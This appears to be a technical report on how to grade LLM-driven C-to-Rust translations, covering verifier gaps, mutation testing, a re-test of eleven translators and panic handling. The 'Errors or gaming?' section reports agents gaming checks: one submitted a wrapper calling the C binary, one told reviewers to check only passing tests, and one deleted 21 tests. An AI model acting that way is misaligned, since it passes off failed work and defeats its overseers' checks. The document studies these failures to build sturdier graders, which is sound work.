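The grader should keep the agreed C header or Rust signatures outside the submission and restore them before every build. This matters in a design like CRUST-Bench's, where the translator fills in function bodies in the same files that define the interface and could therefore change a signature.

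For a Rust function, one line in the grader's harness can enforce the signature:

```rust
const _: fn(&[u8]) -> u32 = sum_csv_core::sum_bytes;
```

The build fails if the translator changes the parameter to `&str`, returns a `Result` or marks the function as unsafe. The translator can request an interface change if there is a good reason for one, and the grader can then update the harness and rerun all the tests.

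#### Deliberately wrong translations

Coverage shows that a function ran, but a harness can run a function and ignore its result. A more direct test is to give the harness translations with known errors and check that it rejects them. For `sum_csv`, these could include:

| Wrong translation | Input that exposes it | C result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| always returns 0 | `3,14,25` | 42 | 0 |
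| leaves out the last number | `3,14,25` | 42 | 17 |
| stops at a byte that isn't ASCII | `1`, byte 255, `2` | 12 | 1 |
| stops at the largest `u32` instead of wrapping | `4294967295,1` | 0 | 4294967295 |

A harness that skips invalid UTF-8 could still catch the third error by testing an accented letter, so the grader should also include a wrong version that fails only on invalid UTF-8. If the interface allows errors, the grader should include another wrong version that returns an error for every input, because a harness that skips errors would accept it.

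Klaus used a similar check on the kernel parser. An optional setting restores a known vulnerability, in which the parser allocates space for fewer items than it later writes. On the same input, AddressSanitizer detected the C version's invalid write, while the Rust version panicked. The check worked because the team kept the original allocation code instead of giving the parser an oversized buffer.

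With a fixed C ABI, the grader can test the harness before any translation exists by making wrong versions of the original C, changing one operator or constant at a time. Some changes won't affect the output, such as replacing `total + number` with `number + total`, so a person has to look at the versions the harness accepts. The grader should also compare the unchanged C with itself, because any mismatch comes from the harness, the build or behavior that varies between runs.

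## What re-testing of released translations shows about the checks

In a November 2026 study, Hassnain surveyed 34 C-to-Rust translators and found that only Heimdall's developers had tested their own checks on translations known to be wrong. Heimdall translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Hassnain then re-tested translations released with eleven of the systems, using the original C as the oracle. All eleven releases contained defective Rust, and in seven of them the system's own check had accepted some of the defective code.

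### Which translators the study covers

The survey includes systems that use a language model to write or repair the Rust, were public by October 31, 2026, and report a success rate from an automatic check. Of 69 candidates, 34 qualified. In 25 of these, the repair loop runs the translation on test inputs and passes failures back to the model, so a high success rate on those inputs is weak evidence that the translation works on others. Only six of the 25, including Reboot and ORBIT, have results on held-out inputs, and two of the six have them only for a subset.

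The re-test needed both the original C and the system's own Rust, in a form that runs as an ordinary program. Eleven systems met this condition, some only in part. PtrTrans, for example, translated 16 projects, but its developers released the Rust for only one.

### How the re-test works

Hassnain built each C program and its translation, ran both on the same inputs, and compared everything observable: return values, printed text, exit codes, written files and, for libraries, the sequence of results and callbacks. Fixed scripts generated all but three of the inputs, without a language model:

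- Integer arguments took the ends of their range, powers of two and their neighbors, and some values in between.
- Command-line programs ran with single options and pairs of options. Their input files included empty, binary, multibyte and large ones, and some runs named a missing file or a folder.
- Libraries received fixed sequences of calls.

A difference between the C and the Rust counts only if the C has no undefined behavior on that input. No tool detects all undefined behavior, so the rule combines several tests. The C must run without a report from AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer under both GCC and Clang. It must also give the same result at three optimization levels, and with `char` treated as signed and as unsigned.

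For `sum_csv`, this rule would exclude the unterminated buffer but count the input `4294967295,1`, whose overflow is well-defined in C.

Of 180 candidate defects, 160 remained after exclusions. Hassnain added some exclusion rules after seeing the cases they covered. This can bias a study, but those rules lowered the total by only three.

### Results

In this study, each cause in the Rust source counts as one defect, however many inputs expose it. The 160 defects are in 126 translations. Hassnain classes 93 as outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C is still well-defined. In another 12, some users would prefer the Rust's behavior, which differs from the C's because it fixes a bug or matches an output the developers had recorded as expected.

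The last column of the table concerns the re-test's own power to find bugs, explained below.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs the re-test caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (integer functions), 60% (array functions) |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 (13 without a record) | not given |
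| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% (integer functions) |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no record | not given |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no record | not given |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |

These figures don't rank the translators, because the programs, the inputs and the underlying models all differ.

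The systems' checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, and 56 of those contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the C and the Rust on an input that exposes the defect. C2SaferRust's recorded checks ran 47 inputs on programs that Hassnain tested with 8,574.

The inputs missing from the tests were often simple. Syzygy's Rust translation of the Zopfli compressor outputs nothing for an empty file, whereas the C version always writes a final block. The million random test inputs reported for Syzygy were all at least 10 characters long. In a library translated by His2Trans, a function that should append the first few bytes of a string ignores the length and appends the whole string. None of the 14 tests that His2Trans ran calls this function, and the library's own test for it fails on the released Rust.

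In three other cases, the check ran an input that exposed the error but compared only part of the result. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every compressed file, and the normal decompressor rejects such a file. RustMap's check first ran a recovery tool on the file, which removed the zero bytes. C2SaferRust's version of `head` loses 4,095 bytes of its own test file, but that test discards the output and checks only the exit status and error message.

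### A verifier that never reached the comparison

VERT has one of the more ambitious checks among the eleven systems. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, describe how it works:

1. Ordinary software compiles the C to WebAssembly and converts the result to Rust. This copy is almost unreadable but should behave exactly like the C.
2. A language model writes a readable Rust version.
3. A generated harness gives both versions the same input and asserts that their outputs are equal.
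4. A tool called bolero runs the harness on random inputs for up to two minutes.
5. If bolero finds no difference, Kani, a model checker, runs the harness with a symbolic input, which stands for many possible values at once. Kani follows each loop only up to a fixed number of rounds.

With the language model Claude 2, 54% of translations passed the random tests and 42% passed the bounded Kani run.

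The harness that Hassnain found in the release instead runs the model's Rust on the fixed value 12, then gives the reference copy a symbolic input that can be 0 or 1, so the two versions never run on the same input. The assertion that compares them is also unreachable, possibly because of the loop limit. In bounded mode, Kani drops any path that needs more iterations than the limit without reporting it, so a function that loops 12 times for the input 12 may never reach the comparison.

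An assertion that never runs can't fail, so Kani reports success. None of the 90 bounded Kani passes in VERT's records reaches the assertion, and 21 of those passes are for defective translations.

One of the 21 computes hexagonal numbers. The C returns *n*(2*n* − 1), while the Rust adds up a series that equals *n*². For *n* = 3, the C gives 15 and the Rust gives 9. Repairing the harness alone would not have exposed this error, because the formulas agree at 0 and 1, the only values Kani could choose.

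The released command for the random tests, which use bolero, only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmarks include any. VERT's records don't show which mode produced the original passes, so they may have come from actual fuzzing. When Hassnain fuzzed the 36 defective integer functions for 30 seconds each, bolero reported failures in 24, but only 6 of these were real differences between the C and the Rust on inputs where the C has no undefined behavior.

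A grader can detect an unreachable assertion by replacing it with one that is always false. If the verifier still reports success, it never reached the assertion.

### A failed test that exited successfully

SACTOR accepts a translation if the project's end-to-end tests pass. *LLM-Driven Multi-step Translation from C to Rust using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this standard "soft equivalence" and reports best success rates of 93% on one dataset of programs and 84% on another.

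SACTOR's developers did not release the translations behind their headline results, so Hassnain tested 34 others that were complete and kept the C interface. Five had a defect, yet SACTOR's check had accepted them. One of the five is Holdem-Odds, a poker program in which the translator had left a stub that returns true for every card. The project's test detected the problem and printed a failure message, but it exited with code 0, which by convention means success. SACTOR's check used only the exit code.

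Here the input exposed the defect, but the test reported the correct verdict somewhere the check did not read. Test programs written for people to read often behave this way. Running a deliberately wrong program through the check would have revealed the problem. This would not have helped with the other four defective translations, because SACTOR's tests never ran an input that exposes the defect.

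### Rejected files in a release

*Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLOURINE, which compares C and Rust functions by differential fuzzing. In every defective case Hassnain found, the fuzzer had worked correctly and the error occurred later, when the release was assembled.

Of the 286 files released as successes, 20 are first attempts that the fuzzer had rejected. The loop later produced a passing version of each, but the release contains the earlier one. Six of the 20 are defective.

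One of the six should pack four bytes into a single 32-bit number. The C code widens each byte before shifting it into position. The Rust code shifts each byte while it is still 8 bits wide, which has no effect, then adds the four values. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337.

FLOURINE's published success rate could still be accurate, since an accepted version existed, but anyone who used the released file would get the wrong function. Comparing file hashes would have revealed all 20 cases.

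### Planted bugs and the re-test's own gaps

A re-test can miss bugs too. Hassnain used mutation analysis to measure how many, planting one small bug at a time in a translation that agreed with the C, rerunning the harness, and counting how often it reported a difference. Each bug swapped a comparison or arithmetic operator, changed a constant by one or, for VERT, computed an integer expression in floating point.

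Suppose someone changes the test for digits in `sum_csv` from "at most 9" to "less than 9". The input `3,14,25` still gives 42, because it contains no 9. A harness with only that input would miss the bug, even though the changed line runs for every digit.

The harness for C2SaferRust caught 20% of the planted bugs. Among those it missed were 935 that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, 619 of them in code that no input reached. C2SaferRust's utilities therefore have at least the nine defects already found, and the one utility in which none was found may well have some too. The harness for PtrTrans caught 91% of 64 planted bugs, but that result covers a single small library.

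Even a high rate may overstate how well the checks catch a language model's mistakes. Changing one operator is a simpler mistake than those a model often makes, such as choosing a Rust function that handles unusual input differently from its C counterpart.

### Other limits of the study

The other 23 systems in the survey had no translations that Hassnain could re-test, so nobody knows how they would have done. Developers who publish runnable code may be more careful than average, or their systems may be older. VERT's published results, for instance, come from models such as Claude 2, which was long out of date by late 2026.

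Hassnain is also the study's only author and relied on a language-model assistant to group differences into defects, classify them and decide which to exclude. As a check, Hassnain labeled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but differed on whether to count two cases. In one, the assistant had wrongly excluded an ACTOR defect. Twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole study. The individual defects are easier to trust because each comes with an input that anyone can run.

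### ACTOR and the limits of hidden tests

The re-test of ACTOR is the most relevant to TRACTOR, because ACTOR's developers did measure success on held-out inputs. Schesch and Ernst give the agent a folder that contains only the C source and its build files. The agent first translates the whole project and fixes compiler errors. It then writes its own tests, runs the C and the Rust on them, and repairs any mismatch. It never sees the benchmark's test vectors.

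With this simple design, ACTOR passed 319 of TRACTOR's 338 cases on Claude Code and 325 on Kiro. Translating and validating the whole benchmark on Kiro cost $93. On Claude Code, removing the instruction to compile, read the errors and try again reduced the score to 249, because the agent stopped too early on hard cases.

Schesch and Ernst also ran ACTOR on 87 projects from CRUST-Bench, leaving out 13 with faulty test suites. It passed the tests for 56 projects without access to them and for 82 when it could use them for repairs. For 21 of the 26 additional projects, the test expected something that the C code never does, so most of the gap comes from wrong tests rather than overfitting to visible ones. One test required output without a final newline, although the C program prints one. The other five projects had translation errors. Held-out tests can therefore be wrong as well as incomplete,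 which is a good reason to take the expected outputs from the C program.

Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that an agent's own tests tend to cover behavior it already understands and may miss edge cases. The re-test supports this and shows that TRACTOR's hidden vectors have a similar gap. Hassnain tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed the hidden vectors. Those 26 fall into three groups:

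- Fourteen differ from the C only in how they read numbers. Rust's standard parsing function rejects `" 12"` because of the leading space, and it rejects `3.14` where the program wants a whole number. C's `scanf` accepts the first and reads the second as 3.
- Nine crash when the input isn't valid UTF-8 or when an expected item is missing.
- Three differ in other ways, such as how they handle very long lines.

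The 1,129 recorded ACTOR inputs that Hassnain replayed exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already counted as failures. The test vectors' expected outputs were therefore adequate, but the vectors lacked whole kinds of input. Keeping tests hidden stops a translator from tuning its code to them, but it doesn't make them varied. Anyone who reuses the TRACTOR corpus could easily add decimals, numbers with leading spaces, invalid UTF-8 and truncated input.

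### Searching for inputs that disagree

Another approach is to have an agent look for inputs on which the C and the Rust behave differently. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) presents such a system, ACToR (Adversarial C To Rust), which is unrelated to the similarly named ACTOR.

A translator agent first writes safe Rust that passes 15 starting tests. A second agent, the discriminator, reads the C and the Rust, adjusts a differential fuzzer for them and adds three tests that the Rust fails. The translator then has to make the Rust pass the enlarged set without unsafe code, and the cycle repeats ten times. After each agent's turn, ordinary software undoes any change the agent made outside its own files, so the translator can't edit the tests. The software also compiles the C in two ways and rejects a test if the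 results differ, which filters out some undefined behavior.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average pass rate on hidden tests for translations of six small command-line programs rose from 89.2% to 98.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, reached 94.7% without the discriminator. The system also raised the pass rate of seven C2SaferRust translations from 76.3% to 92.9%.

Li and colleagues compared ACToR with a method in which the second agent only tried to cover more lines of the C code. On 57 BSD utilities, ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage method's tests, while the coverage method's translations passed only 58.4% of ACToR's tests. Part of this difference arises because ACToR keeps only tests that a translation has already failed. Still, on the six small programs, the coverage method reached more lines and produced worse translations. A grader who uses line coverage to choose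 held-out inputs could miss translation errors in the same way.

The result also qualifies Eniser and colleagues' earlier conclusion that counterexamples from a random fuzzer were ineffective feedback for a language model. ACToR's counterexamples come from an agent that has read both programs, and its models are newer, so either change could explain the improvement.

ACToR handles only single-threaded command-line programs with repeatable output, and running it on the 57 utilities cost about $1,600. Its discriminator would also be useful in an acceptance gate if the grader runs it after translation ends, because tests are no longer held out once the translator has received them.

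#### Challenging translation advice

In *Translator vs. Challenger*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use an adversary earlier in the process. Their system, TRAIL, collects advice, such as how to translate a C buffer and its length, from past failures and repairs. For each piece of advice, it records when the advice applies, what it should achieve, what the translation must preserve and what could go wrong.

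TRAIL's Challenger agent writes a small C program on which a piece of translation advice might fail, along with a Rust interface and tests. The Translator follows the advice, and if the result fails, a third agent revises the advice. TRAIL keeps the revision only if the same challenge then succeeds. It also tests up to three pieces of advice together, because advice that works separately can conflict. In one case, the Challenger showed that copying a whole fixed-size C text buffer into Rust could expose the unused zero bytes after the text. The revised advice was to stop copying at the first zero byte unless the program treats the buffer as raw data.

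On all 100 CRUST-Bench projects, TRAIL improved the share that passed every test:

| Model | Repair loop without advice (Self-Repair) | TRAIL with unchallenged advice | Full TRAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 54% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 49% | 54% |

The challenges added 5 to 13 percentage points to the pass rate, but TRAIL measures that rate on the same project tests it uses to guide up to three rounds of repair. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't establish equivalence, and plan to add fuzzing and differential testing. The Challenger improves the translator, so a grader still needs an independent check of the finished code.

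Their figures also show how much a score depends on how researchers apply a benchmark. They report that C2Rust's output passed the tests for 98% of CRUST-Bench projects, whereas Schesch and Ernst report that it compiled for none of their 87 projects. The results probably differ because only one of the two setups required the output to fit the benchmark's Rust interfaces.

### Errors or gaming?

Nothing in the re-test suggests that a model gamed a check on purpose. A parser that rejects a leading space, a mask with the wrong shift and a compressor that doesn't handle the empty file all look like honest mistakes. The poker stub is more like unfinished work than a trick. But gaming doesn't require intent, and all 86 accepted translations passed a check without behaving like the original C.

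Agents translating C to Rust sometimes take shortcuts that look deliberate. Wang and colleagues, who developed Reboot, tried to translate a Python interpreter of about 23,000 lines in one piece instead of feature by feature. The translating agent submitted a program that called the original C binary. After the system caught this, the managing agent in a second attempt told the reviewing agents to check only the tests that already passed. A new managing agent did the same in the repeat run meant to double-check the result. In another translation, a validating agent deleted 21 tests that it was supposed to update.

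The same gaps let through both accidental and deliberate failures. VERT's check would accept *n*² in place of *n*(2*n* − 1) whether the model produced the wrong formula by mistake or to exploit the fact that the check never compared the two. An input of 3 exposes the error in either case. A check based only on an exit code will also accept a stub, whether accidental or deliberate.

Whether a model's errors are intentional affects how far a grader can rely on measured detection rates. Planted bugs fall at arbitrary places in the code, as unintentional errors roughly do, so a harness that catches 90% of planted bugs should catch many unintentional errors too. But a model that knows the test inputs, or has learned their pattern over many repair attempts, can produce code that is wrong only in behavior the tests don't check. A harness could then catch 90% of planted bugs and still miss every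 error the model introduced. Drawing new inputs for each submission, from scripts the translator has never seen, makes it much harder to predict what will go untested.

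## Panics, aborts and early exits

A translator could replace the body of `sum_bytes`, the safe core of the running example, with a single line:

```rust
pub fn sum_bytes(_buf: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

A crate that panics on every call can still compile with unsafe code forbidden, contain no C, and run under Miri without any undefined behavior being found. A less obvious version could handle short, well-formed strings correctly and panic on everything else.

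When a bounds check fails, the program stops before the invalid access, so stopping is memory-safe. The Rust Project also counts aborting and deadlocking as safe. Only a comparison with the C program can reject a translation that stops too often, and that comparison needs a rule for each way of stopping, such as a panic, an abort or an early exit.

### How a Rust program can stop

By default, a panic unwinds, meaning Rust exits the running functions one by one and cleans up their data. Rust's *Panic* explains that this continues until it reaches a point of recovery, such as a thread boundary. A panic in the main thread ends the program with exit code 101, according to Rust's standard library documentation. A panic in any other thread ends only that thread, so the program may still finish with code 0.

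A developer can set panics to abort the whole process immediately instead of unwinding. A program can catch a panic with `catch_unwind` and carry on, but only if panics unwind. A translation that relies on catching panics therefore behaves differently under the two settings.

The function `std::process::exit` ends the program with a given exit code. Rust's *Function exit* warns that the function runs no destructors, the code that cleans up data. C's `exit` writes out any output still waiting in C's standard buffers, but Rust's `BufWriter`, which collects output into larger pieces, relies on its destructor to do this. A translation that copies a call to `exit(0)` may therefore look faithful but lose the end of the output.

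An unfinished function often contains `todo!()` or `unimplemented!()`. Both macros compile regardless of the function's return type and panic only when execution reaches them.

| What happens | Test runner | cargo-fuzz | Miri |
|---|---|---|---|
| panic with unwinding | exit code 101 | crash | no undefined behavior |
| panic set to abort | the signal SIGABRT | crash | abnormal termination |
| deliberate exit | the chosen code | crash | no undefined behavior |
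| caught panic | whatever the program does next | crash | no undefined behavior |
| endless loop | nothing until a time limit | timeout, by default after 20 minutes | nothing until a time limit |
| unfinished function | a panic, if a test reaches it | crash, if an input reaches it | no undefined behavior |

The test runner in this table starts a new process for each input. In `cargo test`, a panic normally fails one test and the others continue. cargo-fuzz aborts the process as soon as a panic starts, so it reports even a caught panic as a crash. A fuzzer that checks only for signals would treat a panic's exit code, 101, as a normal finish.

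A grader should record Miri's "abnormal termination" error separately from undefined behavior, because Miri does not use that error to report undefined behavior. According to Rust's *Function abort*, a direct call to `abort` skips the panic hook, the code that normally prints the panic message, so the test log may not show why the program stopped.

#### Panics at the C boundary

A panic in a translated library can crash the C program that called it. Since Rust 1.81, a panic that would unwind out of an `extern "C"` function aborts the process. A function declared `extern "C-unwind"` lets the panic continue into the caller, which Rust's documentation describes as undefined behavior if the caller's code does not support unwinding. A grader should reject `extern "C-unwind"` in the wrapper of a translated C library.

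The wrapper could instead catch the panic and return an error value. This works for many C functions but not for `sum_csv`, where every `u32` is a possible sum, so any error value would look like a real result.

### A decision table for comparing the programs

The grader should first run the C program alone to decide which row of the table applies. A sanitizer report, or a result that changes with the optimization level, puts the input in the undefined row. An error code, an error return value or a failed `assert` puts it in the error row. If the translator could choose the row, it could excuse any panic as a response to undefined behavior.

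| | Rust gives the same result | Rust gives a different result | Rust panics | Rust exits early | Rust hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C completes** | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| **C reports an error** | accept | reject | reject, unless the C aborts too | reject, unless the C exits in the same way | reject |
| **C has undefined behavior** | accept if the Rust has no memory error | review | allow, but count | allow if the code signals failure | review |

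When the C program completes, the translation has to produce the same answer. Hassnain counts a panic or segmentation fault as a crash if the C completes on the same input, and found 30 crashes in the re-tested translations. RustMap's version of bzip2 panics on a one-byte file. One AdaTrans program panics when its input is the number 1, but AdaTrans's own check accepted it because the fuzzer never tried that value.

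An early exit with code 0 is also a failure if any output is missing. In a library it is always a failure, because the C function returns to its caller.

Hassnain records hangs but does not count them as defects. That caution suits a study of wrong results, but an acceptance gate should reject a translation that hangs where the C program finishes, because it can't replace the original. The time limit should be a generous multiple of the C program's running time. The grader should also repeat any timeout on an idle machine before rejecting the translation.

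A panic is a poor substitute for an error reported by the C code. For example, `grep` returns 1 if it finds no match and 2 if an error occurs, and scripts rely on the difference. A Rust version that panicked would return 101 in both cases. TRACTOR's test vectors for executables include the return code, so they can catch this. In a library, the C caller can handle an error value and continue, but it can't recover if the wrapper aborts the process.

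The exception is a C program that aborts on purpose, for example through a failed `assert`. A panic can replace the abort, but the exit status matches only if the build sets panics to abort. The wording of the error message matters less, and Hassnain ignores differences that appear only on standard error.

When the C program has undefined behavior on an input, its result can't serve as the correct answer. The Rust must still be free of memory errors, so the grader should keep running Miri and the sanitizers on these inputs.

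### Preserve, stop or repair

Researchers disagree about what a translation should do in the undefined row. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies its argument into an eight-byte buffer and compares it with a password. A long argument overflows the buffer and overwrites the flag that records a correct password, so the program accepts a user who doesn't know the password.

A translation that preserved this behavior would also preserve the break-in. The argument for preserving it is that the compiled C is often the only exact description of an old program, and other software may depend on the program's quirks. TRACTOR's official rule is to preserve the behavior, although its tools skip inputs that the evaluators have flagged.

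Stopping is easier to defend in this example. A translation could panic on any argument longer than seven characters, which would prevent the break-in without guessing what the author meant. But anyone who can supply a long argument could then stop the program.

Google's Gemini repaired the program instead. Its Rust version accepts an argument of any length, compares the whole text with the password, and returns without a welcome if the argument is missing. Wallach judges that the model did the job perfectly. The programmer's intention is obvious here, but less so in another example, a C program that greets the person named in its first argument and crashes if there isn't one. The hand-written Rust version greets an empty name, though printing an error message would be just as reasonable.

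Okhravi and colleagues see arguments both for preserving the behavior and for adding error handling, but they rank a silent change as the worst option. Hassnain's re-test does not count differences on such inputs, so neither choice affects its result.

A workable compromise for an acceptance gate is to allow a translation to stop, and to allow a repair if the translator lists it and a reviewer agrees. A translation may preserve the original behavior only if the Rust makes no invalid memory access. The grader should publish this policy in advance, because a translator following TRACTOR's rule would make different choices.

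### The unterminated buffer

Suppose `sum_csv` is part of a command-line program that reads four bytes from a file into a four-byte buffer and forgets to add the terminating zero. The file contains `1,23`, the next two bytes in memory happen to be `4` and zero, and the C returns 235. The table gives these verdicts:

| Translation | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| safe loop that stops at the end of the slice | 24 | review, then accept as a repair |
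| safe version that requires a zero byte | panic | allow, but count |
| literal version with raw pointers | 235 | reject, because it reads past the buffer |
| loop that keeps waiting for a zero byte | hang | review, then reject |

The version that requires a zero byte could contain this line:

```rust
let end = buf.iter().position(|&b| b == 0).unwrap();
```

The search returns an `Option`, a type for a value that may be missing, and `unwrap` returns the value or panics if there is none. This is defensible in the command-line program, but in the C library the same line would panic on every valid string, because the library's wrapper removes the terminating zero before it calls `sum_bytes`. Those inputs belong in the row where the C completes, so the grader should reject the translation.

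If `sum_csv` is a library function, the table doesn't apply to the unterminated buffer, because the C interface requires a terminated string.

### How an early exit can hide failures

A test program often runs many tests in one process and exits with code 0 if they all pass. Suppose it has 1,000 tests, and the translated code calls `exit(0)` during the third. The remaining 997 never run, but a grader that checks only the exit code records a pass.

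This can happen by accident. Many C programs have a help function that prints some text and calls `exit(0)`. If the translation keeps that call and a test calls the function directly, the test run ends there and counts as a pass. SACTOR's poker test also passed falsely, because it printed a failure and then exited with code 0.

Most Unix-like systems keep only the lowest eight bits of an exit code, so 256 becomes 0 on Linux, as Rust's documentation shows. A test program that returned the number of failed tests would report success after exactly 256 failures.

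#### Counting completed tests

The grader should require one result for each test on its own list and treat a missing result as a failure. It should not take the number of tests from a summary that the test program prints, because the translated code can print to the same output.

#### A completion record outside the program

The separate process that decides the verdict should also record each test's start time, end time, and exit code or signal. For a library, it should mark a test as complete only after receiving the result of the call. Translated code that shares the harness's process might forge a message that a test has finished, but that alone won't make the test pass if the separate process also checks the answer.

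#### Limits on panics

The grader should allow no panics on inputs where the C completes. It should also limit panics on inputs where the C has undefined behavior, because it does not compare those results. If the C has undefined behavior on 400 of 10,000 inputs, the other 9,600 still test the translation well, but at 6,000 the grader would need better inputs before accepting any translation.

The harness should never discard an input because the Rust panicked on it. Otherwise, a translation that panicked on 9,000 inputs and produced correct output for the rest would get a perfect score.

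An overall panic rate can also hide a problem. A translation that panics on all text that isn't valid UTF-8, as some of ACTOR's do, has a panic rate of zero if the tests contain only plain English. The grader should report the rate separately for each kind of input and group panics by the source line in the panic message. If 400 panics occur at one line, they probably share a cause, while 400 spread over 50 lines suggest careless error handling throughout.

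### Panic risks in translated code

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* compared four Rust versions of seven GNU coreutils programs, including `cat`, `head` and `tail`. Three came from the translators C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, which has a language model translate one function at a time. The fourth was the hand-written uutils version. The researchers used Clippy and GPT-4o to look for problems, then examined selected functions by hand.

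GPT-4o reported panic risks in all four versions, including the hand-written one, while Clippy reported none. One likely reason is that Clippy's lints against `unwrap`, `panic!` and unchecked indexing are off by default. The study also found that Clippy often misses problems in Rust that closely imitates C.

According to a comment in TranslationGym's version of `xrealloc`, a function that resizes a memory block, a size of zero should give the equivalent of C's null pointer, but the next lines panic with the message "Memory allocation failed". C2SaferRust's version returns a null pointer when it receives a null pointer and a size of zero, so the caller can continue. The researchers recommend that translators return a `Result`, Rust's type for either a value or an error, instead of panicking when an allocation fails.

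The results can't show how often these programs panic in practice, because the study treats warnings as signs of possible risk rather than defects, and GPT-4o sometimes didn't use the categories in its instructions. A count of panic risks would also be a bad score on its own, because a translator could improve it by replacing checked indexing with unsafe raw-pointer reads, which never cause an index panic.

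### What a panic can cost in service

On November 18, 2025, a panic in Rust code disrupted much of the traffic that passes through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the number of entries in a file used to detect bots. The new proxy, the program that routes web traffic, had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded that limit, the code called `unwrap` on the resulting error and panicked.

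Visitors saw error pages from about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This led the engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Wallach describes calling `unwrap` on an empty `Option` as the Rust equivalent of following a null pointer in C, and gives this outage as an example. The code in the outage instead called `unwrap` on a `Result` holding an error, which also panics. Rust prevented memory corruption, but the service still failed because the code did not handle a file that was too large.

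Cloudflare's older proxy received the same files and kept running. It gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. During the outage, engineers reduced the damage by moving two services back to an older version of the proxy. A wrong result did less harm here than a panic, so a grader can't assume that stopping is always the safer failure, although it would be for a password check.

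An acceptance gate would have caught a similar fault in a translation only if its tests included an oversized configuration file. Cloudflare now plans to treat files it generates itself as cautiously as files from users. Graders should be equally cautious and test translations with configuration and data files that are empty, damaged or too large.

### Static checks and their false alarms

A grader can turn on Clippy's lints for `unwrap`, `expect`, `panic!`, `todo!` and indexing. A ban on `todo!` and `unimplemented!` causes few false alarms, because finished code rarely needs them. The other lints flag a lot of correct code. A lint against arithmetic that might overflow would flag the safe version of `sum_csv`, which subtracts the character code of `0` from a byte. That subtraction can't overflow, because the code reaches it only if the byte is a digit.

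More advanced tools try to work out whether a panic can really happen. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six analysis tools on 25 popular Rust projects and checked the warnings by hand. MIRAI, which looks for unintended panics and other faults, gave 456 warnings, of which 385 were false. One false warning was that a counter might overflow, but the counter was a position in a list that would have needed about 64 gigabytes of memory for that to happen.

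Prusti, which tries to prove that code can't panic or overflow, did much better, with 3 false alarms in 20 warnings. But when Zhang and colleagues ran it on a larger set of 320 projects, it crashed or hung on 92.5% of them. One reason is that such tools depend on particular versions of the Rust compiler. Prusti also doesn't fully support iterators, which Rust code uses constantly. The study covered security flaws in general, so its rates may not hold for panics alone. Even so, rejecting every translation with a warning would reject many good ones.

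Kani, the model checker that VERT used, can check small functions more conclusively. According to *Kani* (2026), the tool treats every panic as a failed assertion, so a successful run shows that no input allowed by the harness causes a panic. A grader could use it to check `sum_bytes` on every input up to a few bytes long. The user has to guarantee that the code terminates, so Kani does not replace a time limit.

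Strict rules against panics also create a loophole. A translator can satisfy a ban on `unwrap` by writing `unwrap_or(0)`, which supplies 0 when a value is missing. The program no longer panics there, but it may continue with a wrong number, which is harder to notice than a panic. Okhravi and colleagues' rubric for manual review gives its lowest score for error handling both to code that panics in normal use and to code that swallows errors. A grader that bans `unwrap` should therefore also search for default values and discarded errors, and test each one with an input that triggers it.
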